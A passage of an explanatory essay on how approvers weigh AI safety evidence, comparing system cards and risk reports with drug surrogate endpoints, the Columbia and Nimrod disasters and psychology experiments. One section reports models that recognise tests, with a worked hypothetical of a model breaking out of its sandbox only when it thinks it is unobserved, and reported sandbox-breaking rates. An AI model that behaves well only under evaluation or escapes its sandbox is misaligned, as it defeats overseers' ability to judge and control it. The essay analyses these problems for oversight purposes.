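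A simple count of criteria also treats them as equally important. A score of "11 of 20" gives the number of questions the same weight as the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities, though only too little of the second is likely to turn a dangerous result into a reassuring one. In the Transparency Index, a company can gain points by publishing its energy use, which may interest the public but has no bearing on whether its model would lie. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a high score partly reflects effort spent on the index.

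The case for these audits is that a weak test is much easier to spot once somebody has described it in full. A virologist who reads a complete write-up of an easy quiz can tell the approver that it was easy, and a developer who expects this has a reason to design a better one. STREAM is intended for third parties who, like the virologist, can judge test methods. An approver who reads only the audit's total, without consulting such an expert, gets little of this benefit.

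In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend reporting a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into a single safety score. In their view, a system card can be authoritative about what tests a company says it ran without being independent evidence that its model is safer than another. Three separate results are harder to repeat to a board than one score, but they prevent a good result for openness from hiding a bad one for behaviour under attack.

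### What it would take to check a claim

System cards also contain conclusions in words, which can be harder to check than scores. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares several common types of claim with the material an outsider would need to verify them. (NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.) One type is the red-team summary, which describes the results when people deliberately tried to get harmful help from a model. In a typical summary, a company might report that an external red team found no "uplift" (extra help the model gives a would-be attacker) above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

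To check that sentence, a reader would need the testers' protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, and the weapons and tasks the testers covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold.

A calculation with made-up figures shows how much the protocol matters. In this example, a safe model has a 95% chance of getting a clean report from any red team. An unsafe model might get a clean report 80% of the time from a few generalists working for two days, but only 10% of the time from experienced virologists working for two months. If an approver initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, a clean report from the generalists lowers that to 17.4% and one from the virologists lowers it to 2.6%, though the system card could report both results in the same sentence.

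Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety has an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. Researchers can usually reproduce an ordinary image-recognition result because the code and test images are public, but a company's conclusion that its model poses a low risk to society often has no method that anyone could retrace. This ranking is their own judgement, based partly on the Transparency Index, rather than a measurement. As evidence, they cite the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment stayed redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results on which the safety claims depended.

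### When the model recognises the test

Outsiders could rerun a test exactly and still learn little if the model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness". Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a finding from this year's *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

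Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, is a recent example. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to see whether it would use files or passwords from outside. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Any board member could understand that result and repeat it to others. But the new model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

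To see why this matters, imagine a model that breaks out of its sandbox in 60% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, the testers will see it break out in only 2.4% of them:

0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024

A model that almost never breaks out could easily get the same score. If both kinds of model are about equally likely to score around 3%, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the score gives almost no evidence about which kind the developer has built.

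None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it, and a well-behaved model could do so every time without changing its behaviour. The 96% figure also comes from the institute's own evaluation, not from Anthropic's sandbox. Researchers could compare the model's behaviour with and without suspicion, but at that rate it would suspect nothing in only 40 of 1,000 runs. Even in those runs, the model may have suspected a test without showing it, because the institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

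OpenAI has the same problem. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) noted. Developers do disclose the difficulty. Page 68 of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

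### What METR saw at Anthropic

Readers of a system card rarely learn what the developer left out. The 2026 reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, are an exception because Anthropic gave METR private material and let it comment on the public version.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that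 the model had automated research in any key field. An approver who trusted the survey would have reached the right conclusion from weak evidence, and might have trusted the next survey as well.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but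 added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. From figures in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it reduced an uncertain estimate to a yes-or-no answer and left out the uncertainty, which an official most needed to know about. An official who read it would have thought that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the company privately considered it plausible that it was above.

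METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

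They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's combined index of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. People leave out much of this when they repeat the finding. AP (2026) summarised it in one sentence, writing that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and did not mention well-specified tasks.

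The public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This matters because, as the theory of selective disclosure holds, readers who know that something is missing can at least allow for it. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, since METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

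Heavy redaction had not been the norm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies from earlier in the year, had no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Anthropic also redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the August report, although it had the right to veto publication. But those reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report. A review based on less confidential information contains less for a company to redact, so a lack of redactions may mean that the reviewers had limited access.

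Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

### Why developers withhold details

The most obvious reason to leave details out is that people could misuse them. A realistic question about modifying a virus could teach an attacker something, and a full description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for doing it again. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for omitting hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body publicly vouches for them.

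Developers may also worry that publishing test questions will spoil the test, because the questions could end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep a test private, but not as a reason to publish no examples at all. They point out that OpenAI published redacted sample questions in 2024. Recruiting human experts for a comparison can be expensive or legally complicated. Safety teams also write their reports in a hurry to meet product launch dates.

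Competition is harder to assess as a motive for redactions. Methods for getting the most out of a model are commercially valuable, and so is information about how a company uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions can be read as a safety argument, since faster progress at rival companies could make AI more dangerous. But a company would also want to avoid helping its rivals for purely commercial reasons. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed, and the mix might vary between redactions.

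Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the secrecy objection by proposing that a developer may make stronger claims when more people can check them. They say a developer should publish its material if it can do so safely. If it can't, qualified reviewers should examine the material in confidence, and the claim can then count as strong evidence with caveats. If the material is too sensitive even for that, the developer may still describe its findings but may not use them to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this rule only for papers at one conference, so a developer that disliked it could publish on its own website instead.

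Many of the omissions in the three spring 2025 cards can't be justified by security or commercial secrecy. Nobody could use the number of questions in a test, its margin of error or the average score of human experts to build a weapon, and competitors would gain little from them. Some of these figures were already public in the papers that introduced the tests, so the developers could have copied them from there.

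## Substitute measures and summaries in drug approval and aerospace

Even a complete system card would consist mostly of test results, but the approver needs to know how the model will behave once people are using it. Medicine has the same problem. A cancer drug is supposed to help patients live longer or better, but a trial that compares survival can take years, while a scan shows within months whether tumours have shrunk. Tumour size then serves as a surrogate endpoint, a quickly measured substitute for the outcome that matters. Benchmark scores and refusal rates are used the same way in AI safety, except that medical researchers have often checked how well their substitutes worked.

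Drug approval is also a useful comparison because the FDA employs physicians, pharmacologists and statisticians who can check a trial for themselves. When they approve a useless drug based on a surrogate measure, the problem is usually the measure, not their understanding of it. The drug cases therefore show what harm a convenient measure can do before misreading by non-experts adds to it.

### What a surrogate has to do

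The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the standard answer in 1989. Write T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment a patient received. The condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Prentice required that, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had does not improve the doctor's forecast of the outcome. This holds only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the surrogate. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, and it is tempting to check only that requirement.

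A hypothetical example shows why a substitute measure must do more than predict the outcome. In a group of 1,000 heart patients, 2% of those with few irregular beats die within a year, compared with 6% of those with many. Without treatment, 200 have few and 800 have many, so 52 die. A drug that reduces irregular beats raises the first group to 800, and if Prentice's condition holds, deaths fall to 28. If the drug also kills 50 patients in a way unrelated to irregular beats, deaths rise to 78. Irregular beats still predict death, but a trial that counted only irregular beats would report the same excellent result for both versions of the drug.

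An AI model trained on the test questions breaks the same condition, because an approver who knows its score can still learn a lot from how the developer got it.

### The heart drugs that passed their test

The heart example has a real counterpart. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for death, and doctors often treated them with drugs (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). The FDA approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the mid-1980s on evidence that they controlled abnormal rhythms. A doctor could confirm from a recording of the patient's heart that the drugs were suppressing the extra beats.

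The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented sudden deaths. According to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Every patient first took a drug openly so that doctors could see whose extra beats it suppressed. Echt and colleagues explain that only those patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

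Everyone in the treated group had therefore already passed the surrogate test. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the treated patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early, also because of excess deaths.

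Doctors would have struggled to notice this harm. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure or a further heart attack. A doctor treating twenty of these patients, all of whom had recently had heart attacks, would have seen twenty reassuring heart recordings and perhaps one more death than expected.

The FDA approved the drugs, and doctors decided whether to prescribe them to each patient. The recordings were their legible evidence. Nobody had compared deaths on the drugs with deaths on a placebo, so they had no such count to ignore. Convenience explains only part of the mistake. The biological reasoning was plausible, and extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death. Even when Echt and colleagues published the final results, they couldn't explain how the drugs killed people.

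### Cancer drugs approved on tumour size

Estimating how often surrogates fail takes more than one trial. It requires following a whole set of approvals, good and bad, such as those made through the FDA's accelerated approval pathway. Since 1992 the agency has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, provided the company runs a confirmatory trial afterwards. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and the usual surrogates are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

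Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, counting each use of a drug separately. By November 2024, randomised trials had shown that patients lived longer in 27 cases and had shown no such benefit in 30. The effect on survival was unknown in the other 33, often because the trial had no comparison group or too few patients had died. The share that extends life is therefore at least 30%, and could be as high as 67% if the drug extends life in all 33 unknown cases. In some of the 30 cases without a demonstrated benefit, the drug may also extend life by too little for the trial to detect.

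Patients want better quality of life as well as longer survival, and Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) counted either as a benefit in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. They looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Twenty had shown a benefit, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet. They examined only the confirmatory trials, and Oncology Nursing News (2024) reported their caution that larger or longer trials might produce different results.

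A confirmatory trial is meant to replace the substitute measure with the real outcome, but it often uses another substitute. Of 48 accelerated approvals that the FDA converted to regular ones, Liu and colleagues found that 19 were based on survival, 28 were based on substitute measures, and one was granted despite a failed confirmatory trial. Edward Cliff, the senior author, told the American cancer research association AACR that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug. Some drugs skip accelerated approval altogether. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a complaint that the FDA grants regular approval straight away on substitute measures, which removes the requirement for a confirmatory trial.

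Timing makes the problem worse, because unfavorable results tend to arrive later than favorable ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers three decades of approvals and reports that drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Naci and colleagues found a similar delay in breast cancer. Drug uses that extended life kept their provisional status for an average of 16 months, compared with 36 months for those that didn't, so most of the patients who got early access were taking drugs that wouldn't help them live longer.

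Legibility bias explains at most part of this. FDA reviewers know that tumour shrinkage is a weak guide to survival, and the law lets them accept it anyway because patients are dying while better evidence comes in. Companies also have little reason to hurry a trial when they might lose a product as a result. If the bias enters, it does so when patients or oncologists think of a drug as simply "approved" and overlook that the evidence was only "reasonably likely to predict benefit". Liu and colleagues recommend telling patients clearly which drugs haven't shown a benefit.

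### Aducanumab and its advisers

Experts couldn't settle the question of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, either. Biogen ran two large trials and stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. After analyzing more data, it reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose had done no better than those on placebo. Biogen said this was because too few of them had received the full high dose for long enough.

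The FDA put the evidence to an advisory committee of outside specialists in November 2020. The committee voted on whether the positive trial, by itself, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The committee also voted on whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given everything else they had seen. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

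In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through a different route called accelerated approval. Brain scans showed that the drug cleared amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It hadn't asked the committee about accelerated approval. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the cancer study with Liu and Cliff.

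The scans were legible, since anyone can see a bright patch fade. But at the high dose the drug had removed more than half of the amyloid in both trials, including the one in which patients did no better. The trials' conflicting results on memory and daily life were the informative evidence, and the FDA had both those results and a committee's recent interpretation of them. Other pressures could account for the decision. Patients' groups campaigned hard for the drug, the FDA had approved nothing new for Alzheimer's since 2003, and agency staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen.

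The FDA had some basis for relying on amyloid. In 2023 lecanemab, another drug that clears it, received regular approval after a trial of about 1,800 people in which it slowed decline by a modest 0.45 points on the same scale. Clearing amyloid may well help somewhat, at least with some drugs. We still don't know whether aducanumab helps, because Biogen discontinued it in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early.

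### When a surrogate earns its place

Patients can also be harmed while regulators wait for the real outcome, so the FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic. Reviewers of the early HIV drugs relied on the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that the virus destroys, but it turned out to be a poor guide. The Concorde trial, which British, Irish and French researchers reported in 1994, compared people who started zidovudine at once with people who waited until they fell ill. Those who started at once had higher CD4 counts but did not live longer.

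Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was a much better substitute measure. In trials of combination treatments in the mid-1990s, patients whose viral load fell and stayed low were less likely to develop AIDS or die, and this held across several drugs. By the end of the decade, the FDA accepted a lasting fall in viral load as grounds for regular approval as well. The American death rate from HIV dropped by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, as the new combinations reached patients.

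The CD4 count and viral load are equally legible, since each is a single number from a blood test that a patient can understand. Legibility therefore can't explain why viral load succeeded as a substitute measure where the CD4 count had failed. Viral load comes closer to meeting Prentice's condition because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping the virus. It doesn't capture a drug's side effects, so reviewers have to count those separately. Researchers also had thousands of illnesses and deaths to check viral load against. A developer with a refusal rate has very few recorded catastrophes to compare it with, and so has much less idea whether it is a reliable measure like viral load or an unreliable one like the CD4 count.

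Relying on weak surrogates can still be worthwhile when the successes are large enough. Naci and colleagues credit early access to cancer drugs with about 76,000 extra years of life for patients in Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain, and 41 produced none. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion. A regulator who had demanded survival data first would have spared patients the useless drugs but delayed the three that helped most. Whether the same trade-off suits AI depends on how bad the failures are and whether anyone can undo them. Nobody can recall a model with public weights the way the FDA can take a drug off the market.

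### Information that survives the trip upstairs

FDA reviewers look at the trial data themselves, but an executive at the top of a large organisation may see only what several layers of staff have passed up. The economist Jeremy Stein analysed some consequences of this in 2002, using bank loans as his main example. A borrower's accounts are hard information, since anyone further up the bank can verify them. A loan officer's impression that the borrower is honest is soft information, which the officer can describe but nobody else can check.

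In Stein's model, staff have to work to find out which projects deserve money. In a small bank where the person who meets the borrower also decides on the loan, getting to know the borrower is worth the effort. In a large bank, head office might send the money elsewhere. An officer who expects that to happen half the time gets only half the benefit of a week of careful enquiry, and so makes fewer enquiries. When the information is hard, the officer can prove the case to head office and win a bigger budget for it, so the hierarchy encourages research instead. Stein and several colleagues later found that large American banks lent at greater distances and dealt with borrowers more impersonally than small ones did, which fits the model.

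Hard information tends to be legible, because a credit score or a pass rate fits in a memo, but a board may be unable to understand eighty pages of laboratory data even when all of it can be checked. A familiar complaint is that nuance gets lost on the way up an organization. Stein adds that if the people at the bottom expect this, they may stop gathering it.

### The Columbia briefing

A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of NASA's space shuttle Columbia during launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing. None of the ground cameras caught a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, according to Spaceflight Now. A group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, asked for new pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all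 seven crew members.

Without pictures, the engineers fell back on Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred, so it looked like a cautious tool. But those tests had used foam of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 1,920. A model that errs on the safe side with a crumb may do anything with a piece 640 times larger. (Later analysis brought the figure down to 400, which hardly helps.)

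The slide on this point was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The figures 1,920 and 3 appeared in its last line, at the lowest level of a nested list. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in information display, analysed the slide for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). He counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings ranging from a barely relevant effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard. He proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

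The briefing, already cut to fit the schedule, took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, the managers who in effect approved Columbia's return, discussed the matter for three minutes. Worried emails between engineers at two NASA centres never reached them. The managers concluded there was no "safety-of-flight" issue. The board wrote that information generally gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, and that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. During the investigation, the board was surprised to keep receiving similar slides from NASA instead of technical reports.

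How much the slide mattered is open to dispute. Tufte took a broad view of the fault, commenting on his website, in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), that "serious analysis requires serious tools". Jean-luc Doumont, who teaches technical communication, replied to Tufte's wider attack on PowerPoint in 2005 that slides are meant to support a speaker and that Tufte judged them as documents. That objection is only half right in this case, because people also circulated the slides by email. In an earlier, similar dispute, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had tried to stop the launch of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, wrote with three colleagues that Tufte had blamed the engineers' charts for that disaster while misunderstanding what data they had.

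A more serious objection to blaming the slide for the loss of Columbia is that managers had turned down the request for pictures two days before the formal briefing. The slide can't have caused that refusal, though a blunter title might have made them reconsider. The engineers expected some heat damage but couldn't say that it would be fatal, so the slide wasn't hiding a firm warning. It also dealt with tiles, whereas the foam had broken the hard leading edge of the wing. The managers lost the engineers' uncertainty when "We can't tell, because our model doesn't cover this" became "no issue", much as Anthropic's private doubts about its threshold disappeared from the public wording.

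A photograph of the wing would have been informative, and so would a test of the leading edge. Instead, the managers left the engineers to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. When the board ran a test after the accident, firing foam at a sample panel, the foam left a hole more than a foot across.

The slide takes up one page of a chapter that is mostly about other factors. NASA was under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time. The safety staff got their funding from the programme they were supposed to check. Boeing had recently moved the Crater work from California to Houston, and the new team was running it on a mission without the old team's supervision for the first time. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to regard the strikes as routine. The head of the Mission Management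 Team looked up the rationale for flying after a previous strike and called it "lousy" in an email.

### A safety case for an aircraft presumed safe

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning, and within minutes the aircraft exploded, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and run onto a very hot air pipe, in a compartment with no system for putting out fires.

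The Ministry of Defence, unlike Columbia's managers, had a safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, records that it took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had designed and modified the aircraft, did the first two stages. The ministry's project team did the third and approved the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

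Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the official inquiry. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a summary of its findings, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately didn't tell the ministry how much it had left undone. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

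Behind all this lay a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", since it had flown for 30 years. A clean record is evidence, but it is weaker than it feels. Suppose an unsafe fleet has a 3% chance each year of losing an aircraft to fire. It will still get through 30 years unharmed 40% of the time:

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

A perfectly safe fleet always has a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. The record was also for a rather different aircraft. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the RAF had been flying the fleet harder since the late 1990s, and the airframes were getting old.

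Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults in military safety cases, which fall into two groups. Some made the documents hard to read. They were too long, partly to justify the consultants' fees, their language was obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. Other faults made the documents uninformative even to careful readers. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them without help from the crews and mechanics who knew it best, at a cost out of proportion to the risks. The consultants searched old design papers and ignored the effects of age. They wrote to satisfy a rule and set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the content, and the finished documents went unused.

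The Nimrod safety case was itself close to illegible, so this isn't simply an example of people favouring readable evidence over unreadable evidence. People could grasp and repeat that the document existed, that somebody had signed it, and that it made a satisfying "thud" on the desk. The informative evidence was in its list of open hazards, which the approver hadn't read carefully, and in the knowledge of engineers at the Nimrod's base, few of whom had heard of the document. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

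Legibility was one of many causes. The summary describes years of upheaval at the ministry, including a target to cut support costs by 20% in five years, and says that XV230 would probably have been out of service by 2006 if its replacement had not been delayed. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had failed to disclose the gaps, which was a problem of honesty rather than format. BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

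Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from the dangers, and bringing the work back in-house, with front-line crews and mechanics heavily involved. Each aircraft would have one short document for its whole life, which would claim only that the risks were under control and that reducing them further would be impractical. He wanted this document to be accessible, proportionate and easy to understand. He also warned about the branching diagrams that often accompany safety cases, some of which he had seen stretch for yards. The top box states that the system is safe, which invites the writer to work backwards from that conclusion. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, the current British manual, includes a chapter on these pitfalls. Similar reforms are under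 discussion for AI.

Several of his remedies increase legibility. This is consistent with Columbia, where shortening the evidence did the harm, if what matters is which information comes first. A one-page Nimrod case that opened with "fuel can reach a pipe hot enough to ignite it, and we have no way to put out the fire" would have been much shorter than the real one, and a busy official could have repeated it to a minister.

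### Choosing cases by their endings

Columbia and the Nimrod became famous because people died, which limits what anyone can infer from them. NASA used slides widely. If managers relied on them for nine decisions in ten, investigators would find that about nine failures in ten involved slides, even if slides did no harm. To show that slides raise the risk, someone would need to compare decisions made from slides with similar decisions made from full technical papers, including all those that ended well. The Columbia accident board didn't make that comparison, and couldn't have made it from a single flight.

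Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The 640-fold gap on the slide is obvious to anyone who knows the outcome, but the managers, if they noticed it at all, had many other concerns during the mission. NASA's list of critical items held more than 5,000 hazards, and the agency had granted waivers for over 3,200 of them. The board conceded that it recognised the "blind spots" in NASA's culture "in hindsight". The Nimrod's fire hazard also stands out more in hindsight, as it was one of many hazards that BAE had left open.

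The drug evidence has less of this weakness. The heart trial randomly assigned who got a drug, and Naci and colleagues included nearly every accelerated approval for cancer in their study period, regardless of outcome. These studies can be used to estimate how often a substitute measure fails. The accident reports can't, but they trace how a warning moved through an organization, which survival rates don't show.

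Studying disasters also misses the opposite mistake, which is rejecting something safe or effective because a summary or substitute measure looks bad. A board of inquiry meets when a shuttle breaks up, but not when managers ground a sound shuttle because of an alarming slide or when a regulator rejects a good drug because the scans were unimpressive. The patients who would have lived longer on that drug never learn that it worked.

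## How non-experts weigh evidence they cannot check

Nobody can repeat the Columbia briefing with a better slide, but psychologists can do something similar on a small scale by giving comparable groups of people the same facts in different forms. Most of their experiments concern used books, charities and research abstracts rather than AI, and the participants are mostly students or paid online volunteers.

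### The dictionary with the torn cover

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the small, intact dictionary or $20 for the large, torn one, according to the essay collection Read the Sequences. Students who saw both offered $19 for the small one and $27 for the large one.

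Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Hsee hypothesizes that when people see one option instead of comparing two, they give less weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone, like the number of entries, and more weight to attributes that are easy to judge, like the condition of the cover.

The $4 gap among students who saw a single dictionary could be chance (p = 0.1), though the overall reversal almost certainly wasn't. A later study in the same paper, with 202 students and two CD players, is better evidence because Hsee changed how easy the attribute was to judge. One player had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), while the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the one with better sound or $256 for the one with larger capacity. Hsee told other students,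 who also saw only one player, in a single sentence that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. This reversed the order, with offers of $222 for the better sound and $177 for the larger capacity.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested the same idea with exam scores. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign university applicant from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam and one of three kinds of background information.

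| What the student knew | Rating for 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students with no background information rated the worst and best possible scores nearly the same. Those who knew only the average score rated applicants mainly by whether they were above or below it, and hardly distinguished between scores on the same side.

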